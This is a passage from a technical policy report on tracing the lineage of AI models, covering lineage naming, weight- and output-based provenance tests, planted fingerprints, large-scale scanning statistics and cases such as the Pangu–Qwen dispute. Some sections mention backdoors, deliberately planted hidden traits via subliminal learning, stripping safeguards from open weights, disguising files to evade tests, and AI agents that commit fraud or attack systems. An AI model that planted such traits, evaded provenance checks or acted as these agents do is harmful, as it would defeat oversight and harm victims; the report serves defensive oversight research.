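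The rule makes sense for sparing small developers from duties meant for large ones, but it is bad for surveillance because it measures the work that went into a change instead of the change's effect. *A framework for automated scalable designation of viral pathogen lineages* points out that a single mutation may be enough to define a new SARS-CoV-2 lineage.

An agency could use two rules instead. Any change to the weights would earn a new number, and a measurable change in behaviour would earn a new lineage name, provided that other people had begun to use the model or build on it. The agency might, for example, put 1,000 dangerous requests to parent and child and require a difference of at least 5 percentage points in how often they refuse. If both models really refuse half the time, the measured rates will differ by less than

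1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 4.4 points

in about 95% of comparisons, and by less still if the true rate is higher or lower. A 5-point rule would therefore seldom mistake chance for a new lineage. The agency would need similar rules for hacking and other abilities, and it would have to keep the requests secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

### Naming and ranking the six models

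In the invented family, P is the lineage that starts with A, and Q is the lineage that starts with E. The agency could adapt WHO's ranks as follows.

- A model is under monitoring if the agency suspects a dangerous ability that nobody has confirmed.
- It is of interest if tests confirm the ability and outsiders can use it, because the weights are open or the safeguards often fail.
- It is of concern if the agency is also at least moderately confident that the model has contributed to serious harm, or that existing defences wouldn't stop it from doing so.

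The second half of the last rule lets the agency act on a model that could help someone build a biological weapon before anyone uses it to build one. Loss of control would need its own severity scale.

Suppose that the dangerous ability is helping with serious cyberattacks, that software makers have fixed most of the flaws these models can find, and that the agency has collected the evidence in the table.

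| Model | Lineage name | Capability | Safeguards | Availability | Observed harm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | Passes the cyberattack test | Refuses 98% of dangerous requests | Open weights | None known | Of interest |
| B | P.1 | Same as A | Refuses 90% | Open weights | None known | Of interest |
| C | P.1 | Almost the same as B | Refuses 89% | Open weights, runs on cheaper computers | Invoice fraud, 300 agents | Of interest |
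| D | XA, from P.1 and Q | Slightly weaker than B | Refuses 45% | Open weights | Attack that shut down a hospital's network | Of concern |
| E | Q | Fails the cyberattack test | Refuses 50% | Open weights | None known | None |
| F | R, taught by P | Not yet tested | Unknown | Held privately by one operator | Invoice fraud, 50 agents | Under monitoring |

B refuses 8 points fewer requests than A, so it gets its own lineage name. C differs from B by one point, so it stays in P.1 and gets only its own number. A refuses nearly everything, but it ranks no lower than B because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. For the same reason, the agency shouldn't add the four columns into a total score. Excellent safeguards would then cancel out a dangerous ability, even though they might last only 14 minutes.

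The invoice fraud doesn't raise C's rank, because almost any competent model, including E, can write a false invoice. If every crime counted against the model involved, the most popular models would look the most dangerous. The agency should still record the fraud in case a pattern emerges later.

The agency can't simply give a model its parent's rank. D combines most of B's hacking ability with safeguards as weak as E's, so it is more dangerous as published than either parent. After the attack on the hospital, which hadn't installed the latest fixes, the agency should reassess B and C, because an attacker with a little skill could make either of them about as dangerous as D.

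F is under monitoring because its teacher, A, has a dangerous ability. F may not have learned that ability, since its developer may have asked A only about invoices. The agency could find out by testing F if it could obtain the file.

### Why a family tree isn't enough

In a Pango-style family tree, each lineage has one parent. Naming D "P.1.1" would hide its parent E, and naming it "Q.1" would hide its parent B. The X prefix avoids implying a single parent by indicating neither, and the database records both. This works well enough if mergers are rare, but Colquhoun and colleagues warn that tree-based names may not suit a virus that recombines extensively. People can merge models whenever they like, and can merge more than two at a time. A model merged from four parents, each also merged from four, could have 16 grandparents.

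Each ancestor's contribution also shrinks with each merge. D is half B. If somebody merges D in equal parts with an unrelated model, and two more people do the same with the results, the last model is only one-sixteenth B. It is hard to say when a warning about B should stop applying. The agency would have to test the descendants' behaviour, because a model with only a small share of B's weights may still have much of B's danger.

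F poses a different naming problem because it has none of A's weights. Calling it P.2 would lead people to expect a statistical test of the weights to confirm its relationship to A, and the test would probably find nothing. But if the agency calls it R and records nothing else, a warning about A will never reach F's users. Colquhoun and colleagues describe a similar problem in bacteria, which can pass genes to one another without being parent and child.

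The agency should therefore keep a network of links between parent and child models alongside the names, recording for each link whether the child received weights or only outputs, how the agency knows, and roughly how much of the child came from that parent. The short names would still be useful in conversation, but anyone searching for every model at risk from a flaw in A would follow the links and find B, C, D and F.

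### Stigma and advertising

Developers might object that official labels would stigmatise them. Health agencies had this problem when people often named early coronavirus variants after the countries that first reported them, which gave countries a reason not to look for new variants. WHO switched to Greek letters in 2021, and CARO tells researchers not to name malware after companies, brands or living people.

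Neutral names would help an AI agency only a little, because anyone could look up who made the first model in lineage P. The agency would do better to rank each model on its own evidence and record who made the change that mattered. The merger that produced D would then count against the person who merged the models, not the developer of A. The agency should also mark untested models as untested, so that companies can't look safer by testing less.

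People also tend to ignore neutral codes. Journalists writing about the KamaSutra worm ignored its code, and BA.3.2 acquired the nickname "Cicada". WHO now reserves Greek letters for variants of concern. An AI agency could likewise choose memorable names for the few models that reach its top rank, before worse nicknames catch on.

The other objection is that criminals could use a public ranking to choose which model to download. CARO left some types of computer system off its public list until malware for them appeared, so as not to give virus writers ideas. An AI agency could base its decision to publish partly on observed harm. Criminals have already used D against a hospital, so publishing its rank would reveal little to them and would warn everyone else. A's rank is more sensitive because nobody is known to have misused A, so the agency could delay publishing it, as with other dangerous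 test results. But some criminals would learn how dangerous A is by testing it themselves, so the agency couldn't safely wait very long.

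## Testing whether one model descends from another

The reliability of an agency's network of parent and child models depends on the evidence for each link. Most developers on Hugging Face don't name a parent, and a developer with something to hide could name the wrong one. An investigator can check with a provenance test, which looks for similarities between two models that are too close to be a coincidence. An investigator who has the model file can compare the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the investigator can only send it prompts and compare its answers with those of other models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) calls the first situation white-box and the second black-box.

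Knowing which model another descends from also helps with defence. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the example of a method for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The method works less well without the base model's weights, so a defender has to know which base model to fetch.

### Comparing weights

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights. In the invented family, the developer of B started from A's weights, so B carries traces of A's random start, while E had a different random start. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a test on this difference in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The null hypothesis is that two models come from independent random starts, and the p-value is the probability that two unrelated models would look at least as similar as the pair being tested.

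An investigator testing whether model B descends from model A has to know how similar unrelated models usually look, and training hundreds of new models to find out would cost far too much. Zhu and colleagues use shuffled copies of A instead. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Shuffling A's units and moving their connections with them doesn't change its answers, and the random weights from which training starts make every order equally likely. If A and B are unrelated, the real A should therefore match B no better than a shuffled copy does. If B came from A, the real A should match much better, because B still has its units in A's order.

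The investigator makes T shuffled copies of A and counts the number k that match B at least as well as the real A does. Then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, none of which matches as well, p is 0.01. A smaller p-value needs more copies and more computing time.

A faster version needs no shuffling. For every unit in a layer of A, a computer finds the most similar partner in B, using each unit once. In related models, most units pair with the unit in the same position. In unrelated models, the pairs come out in random order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order has survived:

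r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position in A and its partner's position in B. If a layer has five units and the last two have swapped places, then Σd² = 2 and r = 0.9. This is weak evidence, because 5 of the 120 possible orders give an r at least that high. But one layer of Llama 3.2-3B, a model that Zhu and colleagues tested, has 8,192 units. With that many, even r = 0.1 would occur by chance less than once in 10¹⁸ comparisons. To combine the evidence from L layers, the investigator sums −2 ln p over the layers and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

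Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 published models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. The p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. Under the European guidelines, that much extra training by one developer would be presumed to create a new model, but the tests still clearly showed that Llemma descended from Llama 2.

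The researchers also checked for false alarms by training two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The p-values looked like those of any unrelated pair. This is a major advantage over tests that compare models' answers, because models trained on the same data often give similar answers.

The p-values are exact only if the models have the same architecture and the known model's training meets certain conditions, which hold for most language models. The investigator can avoid a false alarm without trusting the other model's developer. But a developer can make this test miss a real relationship by disguising a file. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a version that is harder to fool and also works across architectures. It no longer guarantees exact p-values, but they were as expected for 141 unrelated pairs and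 almost zero for every related pair. They stayed almost zero even after the researchers had retrained whole layers of one model from scratch. This version could also identify which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Both versions of the test would probably connect A with B, C and D, and E with D. They should find no connection between A and F, because F was trained on A's answers but started from its own randomly initialized weights. They also can't distinguish a parent from a sibling. If somebody else had fine-tuned A to make another model, that model would look related to B too, although neither came from the other.

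### Working out which model came first

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, try to reconstruct the whole family tree from weights. They start with the distance between two models u and v:

distance(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖u_l − v_l‖

To measure the distance between two models, the computer subtracts one model's weights from the other's in each layer, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root, then averages the results over all layers. In a family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models on the family tree, so the closest pairs are usually parent and child.

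Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight in one layer, μ is the layer's average weight and E is the mean over all its weights. The method adds up the results across layers to give each model a score. Broad training on varied data tends to raise the score by producing more extreme weights, while fine-tuning for a narrow task tends to lower it by reducing them. In a family of fine-tuned models, the parent should therefore have the higher score. An algorithm then looks for the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link whose direction conflicts with the scores.

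Suppose the distance is 4.0 between A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 4.1 between A and C. The two shortest distances link A with B and B with C. If A has a kurtosis of 5.0 and B has 4.6, A is the parent of B. C is a rounded copy of B, and rounding barely changes the weights, so their kurtosis will be almost the same and might put them in the wrong order. A person could settle the order by looking at the weights, because C's all sit on a coarse grid that rounding B would produce, and nobody can recover B's exact weights from C.

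Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on more than 500 models, most of which they had trained themselves. They counted a link as correct only if it joined the right models in the right direction. Some of the models used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computing power by adding a simple correction to each layer instead of changing every weight freely.

| Test set | Models | Correct links |
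|---|---|---|
| LoRA, with corrections of varying complexity | 105 | 100% |
| LoRA, with corrections of equal complexity | 105 | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | 105 | 94% |
| Both kinds of fine-tuning | 105 | 83% or 90% (the paper gives both) |
| Full fine-tuning, five generations | 121 | 79% |

Compressing the models reduced accuracy only slightly. It fell by 4% when the researchers deleted 90% of the weights, and by less than 1% when they stored half of the models at lower precision. They also tested five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and correctly identified all but one of the links between them.

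These results are encouraging, but the main tests used models that classify images, so an agency couldn't count on them for language models. The researchers also gave the method the number of families and whether each model came from broad or narrow training, which an agency might not know. The method assigns each model only one parent, so it would get D wrong. It also compares every model with every other. Hugging Face's 2 million models make about 2 × 10¹² pairs, and comparing them all would take 63 years at a thousand comparisons a second. The agency would have to sort the models by architecture first and compare only those that could be related.

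*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score that separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from independent and distilled models, but the score doesn't show which model is the parent. The paper recommends combining it with release records and human review. Release dates would often show which model came first, since a model published in March can't descend from one trained in June. They would mislead if a developer kept the parent private and published the child first.

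*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, producing a set of likely relatives instead of naming one parent. Its method finds a known model that is significantly more similar to the target than expected, adds it to the set, and repeats the search among the remaining models until it finds no more. The set should contain every true relative with a chosen level of confidence. For D, it might be A, B and E. This would suit an agency that wants to warn everyone affected by a flaw, because leaving out a relative would be worse than including an unrelated model.

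### Comparing answers

When only the answers are available, the investigator needs to know how often unrelated models agree. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, find out with control models, which do similar work to the suspected parent but are not ancestors of the model under test. They send every model the same random prompts and record the most likely next token. They leave out prompts such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would continue them in the same way. The agreement between models f and g is

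μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token) / (total number of prompts)

If g agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control, the test concludes that g descends from it.

Suppose that a company offers a hosted model called H, and an investigator suspects that it came from A. The controls are E and another unrelated model, G. Over 1,000 prompts, H agrees with A 620 times, with G 510 times and with E 480 times. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives, for A and G,

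z = (0.62 − 0.51) / √(2 × 0.565 × 0.435 / 1,000) ≈ 5.0

where 0.565 is the average of the two proportions. The p-value is about 3 in 10 million. For A and E, z is about 6.3 and the p-value is smaller still. With two comparisons, there are two chances of a false alarm, so the investigator applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. This requires the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025 and the larger at most 0.05. Both pass easily, and the test names A as the parent.

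The result can depend on the choice of controls. Suppose G was trained on much the same data as A and agrees with H 600 times. Then z is only 0.9 and the p-value is 0.18, so the test fails to link H to A. If the investigator had left G out, the test would have linked H to A with great confidence.

Nikolić and colleagues measured this effect on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face, one of general-purpose models with 1 to 4 billion weights and the other of 531 smaller, more varied models. With only four randomly chosen controls, the PPV (the share of positive results that were right) was 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The results were much better with all the available controls, 10 for the larger models and 57 for the smaller ones.

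| Prompts per model | PPV, larger models | Sensitivity, larger models | PPV, smaller models | Sensitivity, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more true descendants, but it also makes small similarities between unrelated models statistically significant, so the PPV falls. Choosing better prompts helps more than adding prompts. In one comparison, 500 prompts on which known models disagreed worked about as well as 3,000 random ones. When the investigator already suspected a particular parent, the test's PPV was close to 100%.

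This method's sensitivity can't rise much further, because the test can only identify the most similar model as the parent, and that model was the true parent in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test the method against developers who try to avoid detection, or on models with more than 4 billion weights.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a measure of genetic distance from biology. They treat a prompt as a gene and the possible continuations as its variants. Where Nikolić and colleagues look only at the most likely token, PhyloLM samples each model many times and compares how often it gives each continuation. The similarity S of models 1 and 2 is

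S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give a certain continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all prompts. S is 1 if the probabilities are identical and 0 if the models never give the same continuation. The distance is D = −log S.

Take a single prompt, "The farmer came home with a", and three possible continuations.

| Model | dog | cat | fox |
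|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

For A and B, the top of the fraction is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43 and the bottom is √(0.46 × 0.42) ≈ 0.44, so S is 0.98. The distance D, using natural logarithms, is 0.02. For A and E, S is 0.38 and D is 0.96. A and B are clearly closer than A and E, but one prompt is far too few to show descent. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model.

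The PhyloLM paper applied its method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The method grouped most of them into their known families, and with mathematical prompts it correctly reconstructed the tree of five descendants of Mistral 7B. With programming prompts, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place. PhyloLM also put models from the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families close together, although their developers had trained them separately, on versions of the same collection of web pages. A small distance between two models can therefore mean a common ancestor or just similar training data, and PhyloLM doesn't give a p-value to help decide between them.

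Closed models are also hard to compare because chat services add hidden text to each prompt, so two models may receive different prompts even when the tester sends both the same one. *Stemma* (2026) warns that methods based on particular answers can become unreliable when the prompting or deployment changes. Its own method compares models by the boundaries between groups of inputs that each model treats differently, and the paper reports a clearer separation between related and unrelated models than with earlier methods.

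In the invoice fraud, the same pasted instructions could make C and F write alike even if they were unrelated. The victims also have only a few emails, not answers to hundreds of chosen prompts. The investigator would have to find the company hosting the agents and ask for access to the model without the fraudster's instructions.

If the investigator could also get F's weights, they could combine the two kinds of test. If F's answers were much like A's but its weights were unrelated, that would suggest distillation, though shared training data could produce the same pattern. Researchers don't agree on how to score such a case. Zhu and colleagues count distilled models as independent, while *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats distillation as one of the changes that shouldn't stop a good test from tracing a model to its source. That study adapts LeaFBench, a benchmark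 for comparing provenance tests, to models that handle images as well as text. A method could score well under one definition and badly under the other, so an agency should check how a benchmark counts distilled models before relying on its scores.

### Fingerprints planted by developers

A developer can make tracing easier by planting a fingerprint before release, which means training the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can later try it on a suspected descendant. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), each prompt is 16 tokens long and the answer is a single token. Text watermarks, by contrast, mark what a model writes, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of both methods, argues that watermarks aren't enough to show where the model itself came from.

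A planted fingerprint is useful only if it survives later changes to the model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), an early study, put fingerprints in 11 models and tested 51 fine-tuned versions. Long fingerprints withstood the extra training better than short triggers. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) compares six ways of planting fingerprints in Qwen3.5-9B, including one of its own. The table shows the percentage of fingerprints still detectable after each change for four of these methods. Pruning compresses a model by removing some of its weights.

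| Change to the model | Study's own method | MCEdit | PREE | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 98.5% | 90.2% | 49.2% |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 87.8% | 82.6% | 66.7% | 52.3% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 93.8% | 91.7% | 74.2% | 59.9% |
| Storage at 8 bits per weight | 95.2% | 92.4% | 78.0% | 66.7% |
| Storage at 4 bits per weight | 94.7% | 91.7% | 71.2% | 53.0% |
| Pruning of 30% | 68.1% | 62.9% | 48.5% | 37.1% |
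| Pruning of 40% | 17.0% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

The best methods work well after fine-tuning or a reduction in precision, but poorly after heavy pruning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports that most models kept its fingerprints almost perfectly through fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations. In the table, some fingerprints became easier to detect after LoRA fine-tuning, which suggests that the measurements are noisy and that small differences may not be meaningful. The table also covers only one model, and the researchers who designed the winning method ran the comparison.

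Merging is harder to trace, because it dilutes the weights that hold the fingerprint. *MergePrint* (2024) reports fingerprints that survived a merger of six models. When the researchers merged models with different fingerprints, they could still read both. If the developers of B and E had each planted one, a test of D might therefore identify both its parents. But the result depends on how the models are combined, and under one merging method the fingerprint disappeared when a particular model was added.

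An agency can't rely on planted fingerprints alone, because the developer has to help plant them before release. The developers of A and E might agree, but somebody who wants to hide a dangerous model won't. The agency would also have to keep the prompts secret. For models without a planted fingerprint, it would have to use intrinsic fingerprints, which are patterns that ordinary training leaves behind.

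Some intrinsic fingerprints hold up better under pruning. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how a model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, changes between inputs. Its similarity score between original and pruned models never fell below 0.9879 out of 1, while the scores from two methods that compare weights directly fell sharply under aggressive pruning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that the same two methods also weakened on some heavily fine-tuned models, while the score from its own method stayed close to 1. An agency also needs a test that gives unrelated models low scores, because a test that gave every pair of models 0.99 could not identify descendants.

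### Searching a million models

A test that works well on one suspected descendant can fail badly in a search of many models. Suppose the agency discovers a flaw in model A and scans 1,000,000 models for A's descendants, of which there are 100. If the test detects 95% of descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models, it will flag about 95 descendants and 1,000 other models.

| | Descendants of A | Other models | Total |
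|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 998,900 | 998,905 |

The PPV is 95 / 1,095, or 8.7%, so more than nine out of ten alerts are false because, as with the decoy servers, real cases are so rare. Some studies measure tests at a false-positive rate higher than 0.1%. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* reports how many descendants a method detects when it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. At that rate, the scan would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be real.

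This is also why the high PPVs that Nikolić and colleagues measured wouldn't hold in a search. Their collection of 531 smaller models included 383 derivatives, whereas only one model in 10,000 in the agency's scan is a descendant of A.

The agency should therefore treat an alert as a reason for a closer look, and run a confirmatory test on all 1,095 flagged models. If the confirmatory test detects a share s of the true descendants and wrongly passes a share f of the false alarms, then

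PPV = 95s / (95s + 1,000f)

If s is 95%, about 90 of the 100 descendants pass both tests. If f is 10%, 100 false alarms also pass, and the PPV is only 47%. If f is 1%, 10 false alarms pass and the PPV is 90%. If f is 0.1%, only one passes and the PPV is 99%. For a positive result to be right about nine times in ten, the confirmatory test must therefore pass no more than 1% of the false alarms while still detecting about 95% of the descendants.

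The calculation uses the error rate among models that one test has already wrongly identified as descendants, which may be much higher than the rate among all models. Two tests that both compare answers could easily make the same mistake about a model trained on the same data as A. The agency would do better to confirm such alerts with weights, because shared data didn't cause false matches in the test by Zhu and colleagues. Planted fingerprints would also work if A's developer had provided them. Suppose there are ten fingerprints, an unrelated model gives each secret answer 1% of the time, and the agency requires at least five correct answers. An unrelated model would pass about once in 40 million attempts. If each fingerprint independently had a 68% chance of surviving, as in the best result after 30% pruning, a true descendant would pass 94% of the time. At 17%, the rate after 40% pruning,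 it would pass only 2% of the time.

If the agency has all the weights, and the models share A's architecture, it can avoid most false alarms because exact p-values let it choose the error rate. If it flags only models with a p-value below one in a million, it should expect about one false alarm in a scan of a million models. This stricter limit would miss few real relatives, because their p-values were far smaller. The main difficulty is handling the data, since a million models of 14 gigabytes each come to 14 petabytes. But the test works layer by layer, so the agency could start with one layer of each file and fetch the rest only for models that looked suspicious.

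Testing whether models are related works best if the flaw is in a base model. If the flaw first appeared in B, a descendant of A, the agency needs to find B's descendants, but every other descendant of A will also have a tiny p-value when tested against B. In a family as large as Qwen's, that could mean tens of thousands of alerts about models that share an ancestor with B but not the flaw. The agency would then need to know which models descend from which, and the methods for determining descent are much less reliable than those for detecting a relationship.

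Researchers would also have to show that a test's false-alarm rate is as low as they claim. If a test raises no false alarms on n unrelated pairs of models, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Zhu and colleagues tried their tougher test on 141 unrelated pairs, which could show only that its false-alarm rate is below about 2%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 unrelated pairs without a false alarm. Those pairs should include many models with the same training data or the same specialised task, since these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

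For many flaws, the agency could then test the flagged models for the flaw directly. If model A helps with cyberattacks, the agency can give each model the same cyberattack test. It doesn't need to issue a warning about a descendant that can no longer help with cyberattacks, and a model that can is dangerous even if it doesn't descend from A.

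## Tracing origin when development is decentralised

An investigator tracing a model's origin may want to know which models it descends from, who last changed it, or who is running it. If one company developed the model and runs it, identifying that company answers all three questions. When OpenAI revealed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own, the public learned at once who had trained the models and who was running them. With open-weight models, different people have often trained the original, modified it and run it, and the investigator needs separate evidence to answer each question.

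In the invented family, one person fine-tuned A to make B. Another merged B with E and uploaded the result, D, under a false name. A criminal then downloaded D and ran it on a rented server to attack the hospital. If the police recovered the file from that server, they could match its hash to the published copy of D and use a provenance test to link it to B and E. But thousands of people may have downloaded D. The download site's records might reveal who merged it, though that person may never have heard of the hospital. The cloud company's billing records might lead to the criminal. If the criminal had wiped the server and the police had only the billing records, they would have a suspect but wouldn't know which model to warn other hospitals about.

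### Missing and false parents

The easiest evidence of descent is the developer's statement, but most models on Hugging Face lack one, and the gaps compound over generations. If developers name the parent for 40% of models, and each decides independently, the full line from a model to its great-grandparent is on record in only 6.4% of cases (0.4³).

Naming a false parent can do more harm than naming none, because an investigator who sees a blank field knows that information is missing. Suppose somebody removes model B's safeguards and names model A, which refuses nearly every dangerous request, as the parent. A provenance test would seem to support the claim, because B's descendants are related to A too. The agency would have to compare the new model with B as well and notice that those two are more closely related. Checking declared parents at least takes only one comparison per model, instead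 of one for every possible pair.

### Merges with many parents

If a merge has only one unknown parent, the agency may be able to reconstruct it. Suppose it has D and B, but nobody has published E. If α is B's share of D, rearranging the merging formula gives

θ_E = (θ_D − αθ_B) / (1 − α)

With equal shares, E is 2θ_D − θ_B. The agency could try several values of α and keep the one that gives a working model. This method works only if the merge was simple and the agency has precise copies of both files, because the calculation doubles any rounding error in D. If two parents are unknown, the subtraction gives a blend of them, which the agency can't separate without more information.

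Even if the agency knows every parent, it may not be able to trace the problem to just one of them. D got its hacking ability from B and its weak safeguards from E. To measure each parent's contribution, the agency could repeat the merge, leaving out a different parent each time, and test the results. Merging takes so little computing power that this would be practical even with 16 parents.

### Behaviour that passes through data

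Comparing weights won't connect F with A, so the best evidence of distillation is often in the records of whoever ran the teacher model. A company that hosts its own model can see who queried it and what they asked. But A has open weights, so F's developer could have run it on their own hardware and left no record with anyone else. Even a complete record shows only that someone collected answers, not that they trained a model on them.

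The preference for owls that passed between models through lists of numbers is an example of "subliminal learning", which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They found that it required the teacher and student models to share a base model. If so, such traits would mostly stay within a lineage, and the agency would know where to look for them.

The effect also seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, told a Qwen model to love an animal and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only three-digit numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. When the animal was a wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. But this worked only if the test used the same hidden instruction as the training, a line telling the model that it was Qwen. Without that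 line, the share was 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

An agency probably doesn't need to worry much about traits spreading this way by accident. But Nief and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to plant a trait deliberately. A tester who didn't know the right hidden instruction could miss it.

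### Training runs with many contributors

Even a base model may not have a single maker. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 72 billion weights trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and calls the training run the largest of its kind as of March 2026. Other open systems followed, including *Agora* (July 2026).

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the Covenant run without asking permission. In each round, every participant started from the same weights, trained them for 30 steps on a share of the data and uploaded a compressed record of the change. A validator scored the changes and chose which ones to use. For most of the run, the next round then started from the average of the chosen participants' weights, apart from small losses in compression:

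θ_new = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_R) / R

Each round merged R fine-tuned copies of one model, where R is the number of participants chosen, and the run had thousands of rounds. A family tree that recorded every copy would be useless, so the agency should treat the whole run as one base model and keep a separate list of contributors.

The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule. That is roughly a twentieth of the European threshold for incident reporting and less than a two-hundredth of the American one. The resulting model wasn't at the frontier. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

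An agency could still hold Lidin and colleagues responsible, because they chose the model's design and training data and published the result. Most of them work at a company called Covenant AI, but ordering the company to delete its copy of the weights would not have removed the model, because each participant had a full copy during training. The participants may also be hard to identify, because they joined through a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose users needn't give their real names.

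To guard against cheating, the validator checked whether each change improved the model's predictions. It also scaled changes so that no participant could dominate the average. A change that improved predictions but also planted a backdoor might still have passed.

Other methods could make tracing harder. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train and run a model without ever assembling its complete weights. An investigator would have no complete file to hash or compare and so would have to rely on the model's answers. Small groups can also take part in this kind of training. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a model of 2 billion weights over the internet on 16 separate graphics chips.

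### Agents that switch models

Besides replacing an agent's model, an operator can use several models at once. Suppose the agents in the invoice fraud use C to choose their victims and E to write the emails. Someone who studied the emails would conclude that E was responsible, although C made the plan. If different companies host the two models, one sees only a request to sort a list of businesses, and the other sees only a request for a polite invoice. To connect the two requests, an investigator needs the agent's own log, which the fraudster has.

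### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published its Pangu Pro MoE model. Four days later, an anonymous account named HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had copied Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The two main pieces of evidence were a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the weights in the two models' attention layers, and a copyright notice from the Qwen team that was still in Huawei's code (zhangxinyue, 2025).

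Huawei's research laboratory denied the claim the next day. It said that the model was not based on further training of anyone else's model and that its design contained important innovations (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It also said that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

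The copyright notice suggests that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but a model's code is separate from its weights, so the notice doesn't show that Huawei also used Alibaba's weights. The correlation would be strong evidence only if unrelated models scored much lower. It also measured the similarity of the overall distributions of weights rather than of individual weights, and similar designs or training methods can produce similar distributions. Huawei's denial didn't settle the question either, because only its training records could show which weights it had started from.

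HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* disclosed that Alibaba owned the newspaper. No public agency had the job of deciding who was right. Both models have open weights, so such an agency could have run its own provenance tests without either company's permission.

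### Accusations of distillation in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, patterns in the requests and details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are good evidence of who collected the answers, but Anthropic reported no tests of the models the companies made with them.

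The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 13 billion tokens, about 1% of Covenant-72B's training data. But that is nearly as much as the 14.8 billion tokens that Lidin and colleagues used in a final stage to make the model better at chatting. Distillation on this scale could greatly change a model's skills while supplying very little of its general knowledge. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expected measures against distillation to affect mainly the later stages of training, and limits on computing power to affect the large early runs.

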